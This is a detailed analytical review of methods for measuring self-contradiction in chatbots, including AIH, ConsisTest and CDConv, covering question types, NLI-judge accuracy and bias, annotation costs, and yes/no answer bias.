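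Lotfi and colleagues asked a small chatbot yes-or-no questions about its own assigned persona. It answered 12% wrongly when the correct answer was yes and 35% wrongly when it was no. Many of the wrong answers showed confusion that a what-or-where question would not bring out. For instance, when asked whether it worked at a bar, the bot might say yes and add that it worked at a school.

The tagger can also find an entity in a sentence where the bot makes no claim, such as "Have you ever been to New York?" Chatbots like Blender often end their replies with a question. Lotfi and colleagues removed such sentences before generating their questions. Li and colleagues don't mention doing this, so some of AIH's questions may have no earlier claim to test.

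When a reply contains several entities, choosing one at random can produce a weaker test. For "next year" in the New York sentence, the generator might write "When would you like to visit New York?" (an invented example). This question assumes that the bot wants to go there, so the bot only has to name a time. "Where would you like to visit next year?" tests the more important part of the claim. AIH could ask both without changing the conversation, since the questions are left out of its history, but this would require one more reply and one more judgment. Later researchers instead looked for the types of question that produce the most contradictions.

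A chatbot can also avoid contradicting itself by evading questions. "That's a hard question!" is compatible with almost any earlier statement, so an NLI program should label it neutral. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) points out that neutral is often a catch-all for whatever is neither entailment nor contradiction. In AIH, an evasive answer increases the number of questions but not the number of contradictions, so it lowers the contradiction rate. Suppose two bots each receive 100 questions. One answers all of them and contradicts itself 20 times, for a rate of 0.20. The other evades 60 questions and contradicts itself in 12 of the remaining 40. Its rate is 0.12, although it contradicted itself in 30% of the answers it gave.

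Friendly chatter can also hide a contradiction. Lotfi and colleagues tested the program that AIH uses as its judge on the statement "My cats are called snow and winter." The program correctly labelled "they are called snow and puffy" a contradiction, but when they added "I love them a lot" to the same answer, the label changed to neutral. AIH may still catch some of these cases, because it counts an answer labelled neutral as a contradiction if its score is above 0.15. However, this low threshold can also make AIH count a harmless evasion as a contradiction.

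Lotfi and colleagues score "I don't know" as inconsistent because the bot has the relevant fact in its context. This prevents bots from scoring better by evading questions, but it treats forgetting the same as contradiction. Reporting evasive answers separately would distinguish the two. Li and colleagues could have done something similar, because their annotators also recorded whether each answer was relevant to its question, but they did not publish those results.

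## What the 2021 experiments showed about accuracy and cost

Li and colleagues tested AIH on four chatbots: Blender, Plato, DialoGPT and their own DialoFlow. All four were trained partly on the same collection of human conversations but differed in size. Blender was the largest, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Plato had 1.6 billion and DialoGPT had 762 million.

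Each of the four bots talked with all four, including a copy of itself, which made 16 pairings of an evaluated bot with a partner bot. Each pairing had at least 200 conversations of up to 15 exchanges, for a total of about 3,200 conversations. The automatic judge assessed all the answers. Three professional annotators also assessed the answers from 50 conversations per pairing and settled disagreements by majority vote.

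For comparison, three experts from the researchers' laboratory tested the bots by hand. They had at least ten conversations of about 15 exchanges with each bot, without knowing which bot they were talking to. They led the bots to answer questions about earlier topics again, and scored the bots' consistency from 0 to 1. Student volunteers also had ordinary conversations with the bots, at least 40 with each, and the annotators marked which replies were inconsistent.

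### The rankings

| Evaluated bot | Experts' score (higher is better) | Contradiction rate, human judges | Contradiction rate, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | 0.85 | 0.243 | 0.255 |
| DialoGPT | 0.64 | 0.378 | 0.326 |
| DialoFlow | 0.60 | 0.410 | 0.359 |
| Blender | 0.41 | 0.441 | 0.428 |

These rates are averages over the four partners. In the published table, each column is an evaluated bot, although the caption labels the columns as partners. If the caption were right, the automatic rates would range only from 0.336 to 0.351 and Blender would come second, but the paper's text ranks Blender last.

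All three methods produced the same ranking of the bots, and Li and colleagues conclude that AIH measures consistency effectively. But four bots can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match the experts' about 4% of the time. The two AIH rankings also aren't independent, because they come from the same conversations and the researchers chose the automatic judge's threshold by comparing its decisions with the annotators'.

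The experts' ranking looks fairly reliable, because all three arrived at it separately. They disagreed about how bad Blender was, scoring it from 0.31 to 0.55, and none put DialoGPT more than 0.05 ahead of DialoFlow.

The human-judged AIH rates are less certain. The annotators assessed roughly 430 answers from DialoGPT and 870 from DialoFlow. Assuming the answers are independent, the 3.2-percentage-point gap between these two bots has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. DialoFlow's lead over Blender is 3.1 points, with a margin of about 4.3. Only Plato's lead over the others is clear. Even if the measured rates were exactly right, repeating the experiment would produce the same full ranking only about four times in five.

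The results for individual partners are similarly uncertain. Human judges ranked the bots in the same order as the experts only when the partner was DialoFlow. When the partner was Plato, DialoGPT had the highest contradiction rate of all, at 0.500. The automatic judge matched the experts' order with every partner, partly because it assessed four times as many conversations.

A larger problem is that the experts questioned the bots about what they had said, which is what AIH does automatically. Their agreement with AIH is evidence that a program can replace an expert who is trying to expose contradictions, but it is weak evidence about which bot contradicts itself least in ordinary conversation.

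The student conversations could have tested this directly, but Li and colleagues published only the average for all four bots, 0.50 contradictions per conversation. At that rate, forty conversations contain about 20 contradictions, which is enough to notice if one bot contradicts itself twice as often as another, but not to detect small differences. Testing more bots would help too. Finch and colleagues also studied four, and they warn that their conclusions about evaluation methods might not hold for other bots.

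### Contradictions per question and per conversation

AIH ranks bots by contradictions per question, although some bots received far more questions than others. Multiplying a bot's rate by its average number of questions gives its number of contradictions per conversation. The table uses the automatic judge's rates.

| Evaluated bot | Contradiction rate | Questions per conversation | Contradictions per conversation |
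|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.326 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| Plato | 0.255 | 5.42 | 1.38 |
| DialoFlow | 0.359 | 4.37 | 1.57 |
| Blender | 0.428 | 6.37 | 2.73 |

DialoGPT now comes first, with half as many contradictions as Plato. The human judges' rates lead to the same order, with about 0.81 for DialoGPT and 1.32 for Plato. Blender is last either way. (One row of the counts published by Li and colleagues appears to be wrong. It lists 1.61 contradictions per conversation for DialoGPT when it talked with Blender, but a rate of 0.324 on 2.62 questions gives 0.85. The published averages, which appear in the table above, fit the lower figure.)

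Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The rate better shows how reliably a bot stays consistent with a claim when someone asks about it. The count also depends on how many claims the bot makes, so a bot that always replied "That's nice!" would have a count of zero. Its contradiction rate would be undefined, because AIH would have nothing to base a question on.

People who chat with a bot may still care more about how many contradictions they notice than about the rate. They will notice fewer from a bot that says little about itself, because it has fewer opportunities to contradict itself. But AIH's count, like its rate, covers only answers to inserted questions.

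A fairer comparison with ordinary conversation would divide the number of a bot's contradictions by the number of replies in which it expressed a preference or shared something about its life. Finch and colleagues had people label such replies. The resulting rate would take account of how much the bot had said about itself.

### What it costs to find a contradiction

According to Li and colleagues, a conversation between a person and a bot took 246 seconds to hold and 59 seconds to check, and contained 0.50 contradictions on average. An AIH conversation took an annotator 24 seconds to check and produced 1.69. The human time per contradiction is therefore:

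Human conversation: (246 + 59) / 0.50 = 610 seconds

AIH with human judges: 24 / 1.69 ≈ 14 seconds

AIH needed about one forty-third of the human time to find each contradiction, because of three differences whose effects multiply. Removing the human speaker cut the time per conversation from 305 seconds to 59, a factor of about 5. Checking a few answers instead of the whole conversation cut it further to 24 seconds, a factor of about 2.5. Each conversation also yielded about 3.4 times as many contradictions.

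The experiment does not establish that the partner bot accounts for the first factor and the inserted questions for the other two, because it changed both at once. It compared people who asked no special questions with bots whose conversations included them. Bots might contradict themselves more when they talk to other bots, in which case part of the higher yield is unrelated to the questions. If they contradict themselves less, the questions had a larger effect than that split implies.

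Separating the two effects requires conversations between bots without questions. Li and colleagues already had these, because AIH's questions are off-record. The annotators would only have needed to read the ordinary replies in some of the saved conversations and mark the contradictions. At 59 seconds each, 160 conversations would have taken less than three hours. The expert tests combined a human speaker with questions about earlier statements, but the paper reports only the experts' scores, not times or contradiction counts.

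The calculation also treats two kinds of contradiction as equal. Those in the student conversations appeared in ordinary replies, while AIH's are wrong answers to direct questions.

The exact amount of time saved depends on whether 24 and 59 seconds are the times for one annotator or for all three together, which the paper doesn't specify. If they are for one annotator, the human time per contradiction rises to 846 seconds for human conversations and about 43 seconds for AIH, so AIH takes about a twentieth of the time.

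Human conversations may also take longer than this. Finch and colleagues report a median of 8.1 minutes, almost twice as long, for a conversation of about 15 exchanges. They paid raters $0.87 per conversation to label contradictions and needless repetition, which covers about 2.6 minutes of checking at their target wage of $20 an hour, compared with 59 seconds in the AIH study.

Li and colleagues counted machine time as zero, but running the bots does take time. If all 3,200 conversations ran to 15 exchanges, the bots had to produce 96,000 ordinary replies and about 14,600 answers. At an assumed one second each, that is about 31 hours of computing, though nobody has to wait for it and several machines can share the work.

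AIH also takes time to set up. The instructions supplied with Li and colleagues' code require the user to run the chatbots, the tagger, the question generator and the automatic judge. Tests with people also need working chatbots, so AIH adds only the work of setting up the other three programs. If that takes an engineer eight hours, it equals the time needed for about 94 human conversations at 305 seconds each. AIH therefore makes most sense for a developer who tests new versions regularly.

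### How good the questions and judgments were

Annotators judged about 93% of the questions appropriate overall. The share was lowest, at 78%, when Blender was talking with DialoGPT, assuming that this table has the same layout as the others. Li and colleagues attribute most of the bad questions to using a general question generator on conversation. The paper doesn't mention excluding the answers to these questions from the contradiction rates.

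Inappropriate questions probably don't explain why Blender came last. It did receive the highest share of them, about 12% of its questions. But the questions were worst when its partner was DialoGPT, and its human-judged contradiction rate in that pairing was 0.404, its lowest with any partner.

The researchers measured agreement between the annotators by correlating each one's decisions with the majority decision. The average correlation was 0.81, which they describe as high. This method inflates the correlation, because each annotator's own decision counts towards the majority. Three people tossing coins would still average 0.5. A correlation of 0.81 implies that on roughly a quarter of the answers, one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two, so the task was fairly clear but many answers were debatable. The 0.562 that Mehri and Eskenazi found for whole conversations isn't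 directly comparable, because it wasn't inflated in this way.

The automatic judge agreed with the human majority much less well. Its correlation with their decisions was 0.436, and its F1 score was 0.655. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are real contradictions with the share of real contradictions that the judge flags. Out of 100 answers, people considered about 37 contradictory and the judge flagged about 36. The F1 score implies that only roughly 24 answers were on both lists, so the judge missed about 13 contradictions and raised about 12 false alarms. It was therefore wrong on about 25 answers, compared with 37 if every answer had been labelled consistent.

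The totals match closely, but the match depends on the threshold. The judge flagged 36.4% of the answers in this comparison at a threshold of 0.15, but would have flagged 23.5% at 0.5 and 40.1% at 0.1. An automatic contradiction rate is therefore useful for comparing bots that the same judge assessed at the same threshold, but it means little by itself.

Li and colleagues blame the judge's mistakes on its general training data, and earlier results support this. Nie and colleagues' utterance-pair detector classified 84.7% of human-bot conversations correctly when trained on DECODE, but 73.2% when trained on general sentence pairs, including the collection used for AIH's judge.

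About two-thirds of the answers that the judge flags are real contradictions, because inserted questions produce so many of them. With the same error rates, only about 13% of its flags would be correct in the human-bot conversations that Nie and colleagues collected, where 4.3% of utterances were contradictions.

### How a ranking can survive wrong verdicts

A judge that is wrong about a quarter of the answers can still rank chatbots correctly. Let θ be the true share of a bot's answers that are contradictory, s the share of contradictions that the judge flags, and f the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. The share that it flags in total, p, is then:

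p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. The figures above imply that s is about 0.65 and f about 0.20, so p = 0.20 + 0.45θ. A bot that contradicts itself in 20% of its answers would get a measured rate of 29%, and one that does so in 40% would get 38%. The measured rates still rank the two bots correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 9.

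This works if s and f are the same for every bot and there are enough answers for chance errors to average out. AIH's judge assessed about 1,700 answers from DialoGPT and 5,100 from Blender. To find out how many conversations the ranking needed, Li and colleagues drew random samples of between 1 and 200 conversations per pairing, 1,000 for each size. With more than 100 conversations per pairing, the automatic ranking matched the experts' in 95% of the samples.

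All the samples came from the same set of conversations, which could make the ranking look more stable than it is. But a rough calculation from the published rates, assuming independent answers, also gives about 95% for 100 new conversations per pairing, or 1,600 conversations for four bots.

Most of the difficulty came from the small gap between DialoGPT and DialoFlow. When the researchers left out either one, 50 conversations per pairing were enough. They suggest 75 as a general guide, but halving the gap between two bots roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to tell them apart.

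Running more conversations can't correct for a judge that consistently scores one bot more harshly than another. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied this problem in programs that score translations and summaries. Human ratings average out to the right result when there are enough of them, but the average varies a lot when there are few. Automatic scores vary less but can be consistently wrong. The programs could therefore choose the better of two translation systems more reliably than a small number of human ratings could. But across all the comparisons, they chose the wrong translation system in 10% to 18% of pairs and the wrong summariser in 30% to 39%. Most of these errors came from bias rather than chance.

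AIH's results suggest that its judge was biased, being more lenient towards Plato than towards Blender. The human-judged rates of the two bots differ by 19.8 points. If the judge had made errors at the same rates for both bots, it should have measured a gap of about 9 points, but it measured 17.3. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The human judges also found Plato more consistent, so this bias strengthened the correct ranking. A bias towards Blender could have reversed the ranking.

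In *Favi-Score* (2024), von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues show why the direction of errors can matter more than their number. In one example, two systems each win 100 comparisons and draw another 100. If an automatic judge makes 20 errors, split evenly between the systems, the result is still a tie. If it makes only 10 errors, but each turns a loss for the first system into a win, the first system leads by 110 wins to 90.

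A judge's bias can also make the less accurate of two models look better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge scored it 12.7 points behind Qwen and the other 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma.

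If s and f are known, rearranging the formula gives a corrected estimate of the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

But using the same s and f to correct every bot's rate can make the rates less accurate. In the biology test, Fiedler found that this correction put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. For AIH, s = 0.65 and f = 0.20 give corrected rates of about 0.12 for Plato and 0.51 for Blender. The human judges' rates were 0.243 and 0.441, so the uncorrected figures were closer for both bots.

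Fiedler recommends checking the judge against human labels separately for each model. Li and colleagues could have done this, since people had assessed answers from 200 conversations for each bot, but they published only the judge's overall accuracy.

Bias becomes more important as chatbots improve. If one bot contradicts itself in 1% of its answers and another in 2%, their measured rates with AIH's judge would be 20.45% and 20.9%, and nearly all the flagged answers would be false alarms. If the judge raised false alarms on just half a percentage point more of the first bot's consistent answers, the second bot would appear more consistent.

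A judge that seldom raises false alarms avoids this problem, but it may miss most of the contradictions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked conversations with automated agents for faults and recognised only about a fifth of the kinds that occurred. When such a judge flags nothing, the true rate of contradictions could be almost anything. A developer whose bot has a measured rate near zero therefore needs people to check a sample of the answers the judge passed.

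## 2022: which questions draw out the most contradictions

AIH uses one kind of question, about a name, place, number or similar detail in the bot's latest reply. In 2022, two groups tried other kinds. Zheng and colleagues compared eight ways of continuing a conversation after a chatbot's first reply, and Lotfi and colleagues compared open questions with yes-or-no questions.

### Eight ways to continue a conversation

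Each conversation in CDConv has two exchanges. A person wrote the first message, usually a question about the bot. After EVA or PLATO replied, a program constructed a second message using one of eight methods, and the bot replied again. Annotators discarded second messages that weren't fluent, then decided whether the bot's second reply contradicted the conversation history.

| Second message | Example | EVA | PLATO | Messages thrown out |
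|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | "Emm" | 4% | 3% | not reported |
| Question about the bot's statement | Bot says it is in Beijing; "Where are you?" | 31% | 17% | 19% |
| Question about the user's statement | User says chrysanthemums bloom in autumn; "Which season does chrysanthemum bloom in?" | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| The same, phrased "Do you know...?" | "Do you know which season chrysanthemum blooms in?" | 62% | 43% | 13% |
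| Paraphrase of the first question | "Do you have children?", reworded | 24% | 21% | 6% |
| Synonym swap | "Have you had breakfast yet?", with another word for breakfast | 25% | 18% | 22% |
| Antonym swap | Which colour do you like? Which do you hate? | 32% | 16% | 39% |
| Negation swap | Which animals do you like? Which do you dislike? | 28% | 15% | 31% |

The procedure for generating questions about the bot's own statement is almost the same as AIH's and uses a question generator from the same toolkit. In the Beijing example, the bot answered that it was in Shanghai. The program made the paraphrases by translating the first question into English and back into Chinese, and made the swaps with dictionaries of synonyms, antonyms and negatives. One bot said that it had eaten, then immediately said that it hadn't when the question used a different word for breakfast.

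Every method except the short reply produced far more contradictions than ordinary conversation. In the ordinary conversations that Zheng and colleagues inspected, about 2% of the bots' replies contradicted something said earlier. Asking a bot about its own statement raised the rate to 31% for EVA and 17% for PLATO.

Counting the messages that annotators threw out changes which method is most efficient. Out of 100 generated questions about the bot's own statement, 81 were usable, and they would yield about 25 contradictions from EVA and 14 from PLATO. A hundred paraphrases would yield about 23 and 20, and a hundred antonym swaps about 20 and 10. Excluding the "Do you know" questions, paraphrasing is therefore nearly as productive as any other method for EVA and more productive than any other for PLATO. The unusable messages were mostly due to the word lists and small models of the time, and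 a current language model could write fluent versions of all these questions.

The choice of question also affects how the two bots compare. EVA is 14 percentage points behind PLATO on questions about the bot's own statement, but 3 points behind with paraphrases, a gap about the size of its margin of error. A developer who had used only paraphrases might have concluded that the bots were equally consistent.

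### Why "I don't know" is a different failure

The "Do you know" questions have by far the highest rates, but many of these failures are probably not self-contradictions. As with the chrysanthemum question, a bot that answers "I don't know" has forgotten or ignored something the user said, but it hasn't contradicted itself. A developer may well want to measure this too, but combining both kinds of failure into one rate would make a forgetful bot look like one that keeps changing its story.

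The wording of a question affects how likely a bot is to contradict itself. A bot asked "Which season does chrysanthemum bloom in?" has to name a season or avoid the question, whereas "Do you know...?" makes "no" a natural answer. When asked directly, the bots often changed the subject or replied incoherently, which annotators recorded separately. This happened in 16% of EVA's replies and 22% of PLATO's, compared with 1% and 9% for the "Do you know" version.

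Adding the incoherent replies to the contradictions gives 47% for EVA with the direct question and 63% with "Do you know". For PLATO, the totals are 44% and 52%. The difference between the two wordings shrinks from 31 points to 16 for EVA and from 21 to 8 for PLATO. So about half of the apparent increase for EVA, and more than half for PLATO, may be failures that the direct question also caused but that annotators labeled incoherent. The researchers also reworded most of the direct questions but not all, so the two sets of questions weren't identical.

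### Short replies and confusion about who is speaking

A reply such as "Emm" gives the bot nothing to respond to. It seldom led the bot to contradict the conversation history, but it often led to what Zheng and colleagues call role confusion, in which the bot speaks as if it were the user. This happened in 14% of EVA's replies and 27% of PLATO's.

In their example, a bot says it is in the third year of junior high school and asks, "and you?" The user says only "Emm". The bot then answers its own question, saying it is older and in the third year of senior high. This also contradicts what it first said about its school year. However, annotators gave each reply only one label and checked for role confusion before contradictions of the history, so the 4% and 3% in the table are probably a little too low.

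Newer models still lose track of their role when they talk to each other. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents with assigned roles, such as the two sides of a transaction. Agents dropped their role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject. Advanced reasoning models did so in 32.8%. But this tended to happen after seven or more turns, rather than after a single unhelpful reply.

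### Facts from the persona and facts from the conversation

Lotfi and colleagues built their test, ConsisTest, from the PersonaChat conversations, in which each speaker has an assigned persona. They kept 3,125 of about 12,000 automatically produced questions and answers after checking them by hand. They then inserted these questions at different points in the conversations to make 18,633 test cases, with 9,826 open questions (such as "What is your name?") and 8,807 yes-or-no questions. Most test cases were about the persona, and 3,545 were about something the speaker had said during the conversation.

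The program placed each question either directly after the relevant fact or two turns later. The published scores combine the two distances, so they don't show whether the extra turns made the questions harder.

The chatbot was BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters that the researchers had trained further on PersonaChat. A score of 1 means every answer was fully correct. The first row of the table shows the normal test results. For the other rows, the researchers changed what the model received before the question.

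| What the model received | Persona, open | Persona, yes/no | Conversation, open | Conversation, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, then conversation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Only the relevant fact | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Fact added at the end of the persona | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Fact added at the start of the input | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The model did much better on questions about its persona than on questions about the conversation. To check whether the questions about the conversation were harder, the researchers gave the model only the question and the relevant fact, written as a plain sentence. The gap almost disappeared, so the two kinds of question were about equally difficult.

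Next, they restored the rest of the text, but removed the utterance containing the fact from the conversation and put the plain sentence at the end of the persona. The score for open questions rose from 0.35 to 0.66. When they put the sentence at the start instead, the score rose to 0.79, while the scores for persona questions fell slightly. The model evidently gave more weight to the beginning of its input. Training it on personas whose sentences had been shuffled made no significant difference, so it had not simply learned that the first persona sentence matters most.

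Lotfi and colleagues conclude that both the form of a fact and its position matter. The evidence for position is clear, because the last two rows differ only in where the sentence appears. The evidence for form is weaker, because the step from 0.35 to 0.66 involved both rewriting a conversational utterance as a plain sentence and moving it out of the conversation. Either change could have helped.

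A test that asks about an assigned persona can make a bot look much more consistent than it is about things that came up later. ConsisTest also differs from AIH, which asks a bot about its own words. People wrote both sides of the PersonaChat conversations, so BART had to be consistent with statements it hadn't produced.

### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

On facts from the conversation, BART scored 0.35 on open questions and 0.57 on yes-or-no questions. The higher score may actually reflect less memory, because a model that guessed would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones.

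Yes-or-no questions can test claims such as "I'm married", which AIH's what-and-where questions miss, and they have a clear correct answer. But they mislead the NLI programs that usually judge the answers. When the fact was "I am married" and the question was "Are you single?", BART sometimes gave answers like "yes I'm married". An NLI program labels this as entailment because it agrees with the fact, although "yes" was the wrong answer. If the bot says only "Nope", the program has almost nothing to compare with the fact.

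Open questions cause a different problem because the NLI program can accept incomplete answers. If a character's cats are called Snow and Winter and the bot says "They are called winter", the program again reports entailment, although the answer leaves out Snow.

ConsisTest deals with this by combining simple rules with an NLI program. For a yes-or-no question, the rules first check whether the answer starts with a short form such as "yes" or "I do". If the short form is wrong, the answer scores 0. If it is right, the answer scores 1 unless the NLI program finds that the rest of the answer contradicts the fact. An answer without a short form scores 1 only if the program labels it as entailment. For an open question, an answer that contradicts the fact scores 0. Any other answer scores the fraction of the key words that it contains, so naming one cat out of two earns 0.5.

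The researchers compared this scoring with human scores for 1,000 answers. The average squared difference was 0.047 with the rules, 0.220 for the same NLI program without them, and 0.256 for the general-purpose program that AIH uses as its judge. If every score were 0 or 1, this would mean the rules cut the share of wrong verdicts from more than one in five to about one in twenty. The rules suit short factual questions, and Lotfi and colleagues warn that they may not work as well elsewhere.

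The rules also show what kind of mistake the bot made. BART answered 1,628 of 8,082 yes-or-no questions about its persona wrongly (20%), and in 1,411 of these the short answer was wrong. Lotfi and colleagues attribute these cases to a clash between the short answer and the rest of the reply, as in "yes I'm married". Ignoring the short answer in these cases would lower the error rate to about 3%. The bot usually got the fact right but misused "yes" or "no", which would confuse a person but is a different fault from forgetting.

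Showing the judge the question also helps. Zheng and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on CDConv. Given only the bot's two replies, it classified 75.7% of conversations correctly. Their best version, which also used the user's messages, reached 80.4%. A detector trained only on general Chinese sentence pairs scored 65.6%, barely above the roughly 63% it would have scored by never reporting a contradiction. Stronger models also need the context. *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking the claims in a conversation one by one, missed many contradictions until its developers added the full conversation to the judge's instructions, which in one case raised the F1 score by 61.2 points.

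### Questions whose correct answer is no

BART's error rate was almost three times as high when the correct answer was "no" as when it was "yes". *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2022) looked at the same difference in Blender and DialoGPT. The researchers turned sentence pairs from a natural language inference (NLI) dataset into short dialogues. For example, after the line "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", the bot had to answer either "Are you in North Carolina?" or "Aren't you in South Carolina?"

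The researchers had the bot produce ten likely replies to each question and used a trained classifier to sort them into yes and no, including indirect answers such as "Why not?" They report how often at least one of the ten replies was consistent, and the share that was consistent in those cases. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall share of consistent replies. For the largest Blender model, 29% of replies contradicted the earlier line when the correct answer was yes, and 43% did when it was no. For the larger DialoGPT model, the figures were 41% for yes and 35% for no.

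The comparison changes two things, because the second question also starts with "Aren't you". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* by Braun (2025) notes that such questions are ambiguous because it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) says that a negated question can encourage a model to agree with the person asking, so it uses more neutral pairs, such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". For Sato and colleagues' example, "Are you in South Carolina?" would have been a fairer test.

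Braun also found that newer models lean towards "no". He gave five models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts, first with two named options (is this clause valid or void?) and then in yes-or-no form (is this clause valid?). In English, the yes-or-no form increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o gave 1,265 such answers to about 3,400 two-option questions and 2,145 to the yes-or-no versions. When Braun asked whether the model disagreed, so that "no" meant the opposite, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option before. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

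These were single questions about legal documents, so the effect may differ in size in conversation. But a bot that tends to answer "no" would seem to deny its earlier statements if the correct answer to every inserted question were "yes". A bot that tends to answer "yes", as BART did, would seem to contradict itself more if every correct answer were "no". A fair test needs equal numbers of questions with each answer and should report the two error rates separately.

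Models still make errors on open questions containing negation in 2026. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a word such as "not". The models often repeated the original answer, for example giving "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it originally.

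The researchers asked each question separately, so these figures are not contradiction rates for conversations. They do suggest another explanation for some of the antonym and negation swap results. The bot that liked dogs and cats and then named cats as animals it disliked may have changed its stated preference, or it may have processed "dislike" badly and named an animal it had already mentioned. Paraphrases avoid this ambiguity because the correct answer stays the same.

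### More contradictions or more realistic questions

The scores from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. Current systems rarely fail direct questions about what someone said, even in very long conversations. The LongMemEval-S test has 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens each. According to *RecMem* (2026), it has separate questions about facts the user stated and facts the assistant stated in a single session. *MemStrata* (2026) compares four configurations of two memory systems, which search the history for relevant passages and pass them to a language model. All four correctly answered all 56 questions about the assistant's statements and 60 to 67 of the 70 about the user's.

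*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports that a system using Claude Opus answered every question of both types correctly in one of two runs. When the same judge reassessed the 500 answers from that run, three verdicts changed. With so few real errors left, a judge's inconsistency can decide which system scores higher.

A test that produces no errors can't rank chatbots, so researchers have a reason to ask harder questions. Some use guessing games. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model secretly picks a word from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The questioner sometimes asks something that earlier answers have settled, and the model loses if it contradicts those answers.

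Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to think of an object and then answer questions comparing that object with others by size, weight and similar properties. A model fails if, for instance, it says the object is heavier than an elephant and later says it is lighter than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and 13.5% of the games reached the limit of 250 questions without a contradiction.

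Huang and colleagues attribute these contradictions to the model's inability to hold an unstated choice in mind. Their control experiment suggests that this is only part of the reason. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct order of all the objects, 72.5% of the games still ended in a contradiction, so many of the failures must have come from wrong comparisons.

Hidden choices can also change without any contradiction. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model guess which of ten numbers another had chosen. After each answer, they asked the second model, outside the game, what its number was. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43% of turns, but the judge found no contradictions in the answers GPT-4o gave during the game. As in the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe, nothing in the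 conversation fixed the choice, so counting these changes as contradictions would greatly inflate the contradiction rate.

Even the simpler questions of 2021 and 2022 are not typical of conversation. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* notes that AIH asks for a repeat of what was just said, which people seldom ask of each other. Zheng and colleagues describe their word swaps as closer to "hacking" than to general chat. Even if such questions draw out many contradictions, they are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use.

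Follow-up questions are a reasonable compromise, because people ask them all the time. In one conversation from that collection, a speaker says, "I hurt my toe doing ballet", and the other asks whether they practise often. A bot taking over as the first speaker replied, "I don't do ballet myself". A consistent answer would have to give new information that fits the earlier statement. When the researchers examined 50 of the chatbot contradictions that Nie and colleagues had collected, half were replies to follow-up questions.

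To find follow-up questions automatically, the researchers used a language model to calculate how probable each question was with and without the earlier statement in view. The ratio of the first probability to the second is high when a question depends on the statement. They put the questions with the highest ratios and a random set of questions to seven chatbots, and ten people judged each reply. The follow-up questions remained natural and produced about three and a half times as many contradictions as the random ones. At least four judges saw a contradiction in 83 of 1,750 replies to the follow-up questions, compared with 24 of 1,750 replies to the random ones.

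Stronger models also contradict themselves less when asked these questions. For the final collection, the researchers selected replies that a detector rated as likely contradictions. Of the 10,503 contradictions from eight chatbots, ChatGPT produced 113 and BlenderBot 2 produced 1,956. Later researchers have chained several follow-up questions to test newer models harder.

Which bot is better for users depends on what those users say to it. With the CDConv figures, and counting role confusion as well as contradictions of the history, EVA fails on 18% of short replies and PLATO on 30%. On questions about the bot's own statement, EVA fails on 33% and PLATO on 27%. If a share w of messages are short replies and the rest are such questions, the overall failure rates are:

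EVA: 0.18w + 0.33(1 − w)

PLATO: 0.30w + 0.27(1 − w)

The two are equal when w is one third. PLATO is better for users who send a smaller share of short replies than that, and EVA is better for those who send a larger one. The same calculation works for the many other kinds of message in real conversations, if the test reports a separate failure rate for each kind of question. A developer can estimate the shares from a sample of real conversations.

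## 2022–2026: how the opening line, the topic and the partner change the result

The partner bot's messages determine what the evaluated bot has to respond to. If the partner talks only about its job, the contradiction rate applies only to conversations about jobs. Since 2022, researchers have studied how much the first message, topic and partner affect the results. Most of the newer studies measure something other than contradiction, so they are only indirect evidence about consistency tests.

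### A tournament without inserted questions

*ChatMatch* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) had seven chatbots, including versions of Blender and DialoGPT, talk to each other in a round-robin tournament. Each pair talked twice so that each bot could open once, which made 42 conversations of 100 exchanges each. A program supplied the opening line, and the bots continued without further input. Afterwards the program compared the two speakers on seven qualities, including fluency, repetition and consistency, and gave a point for each quality to the better one.

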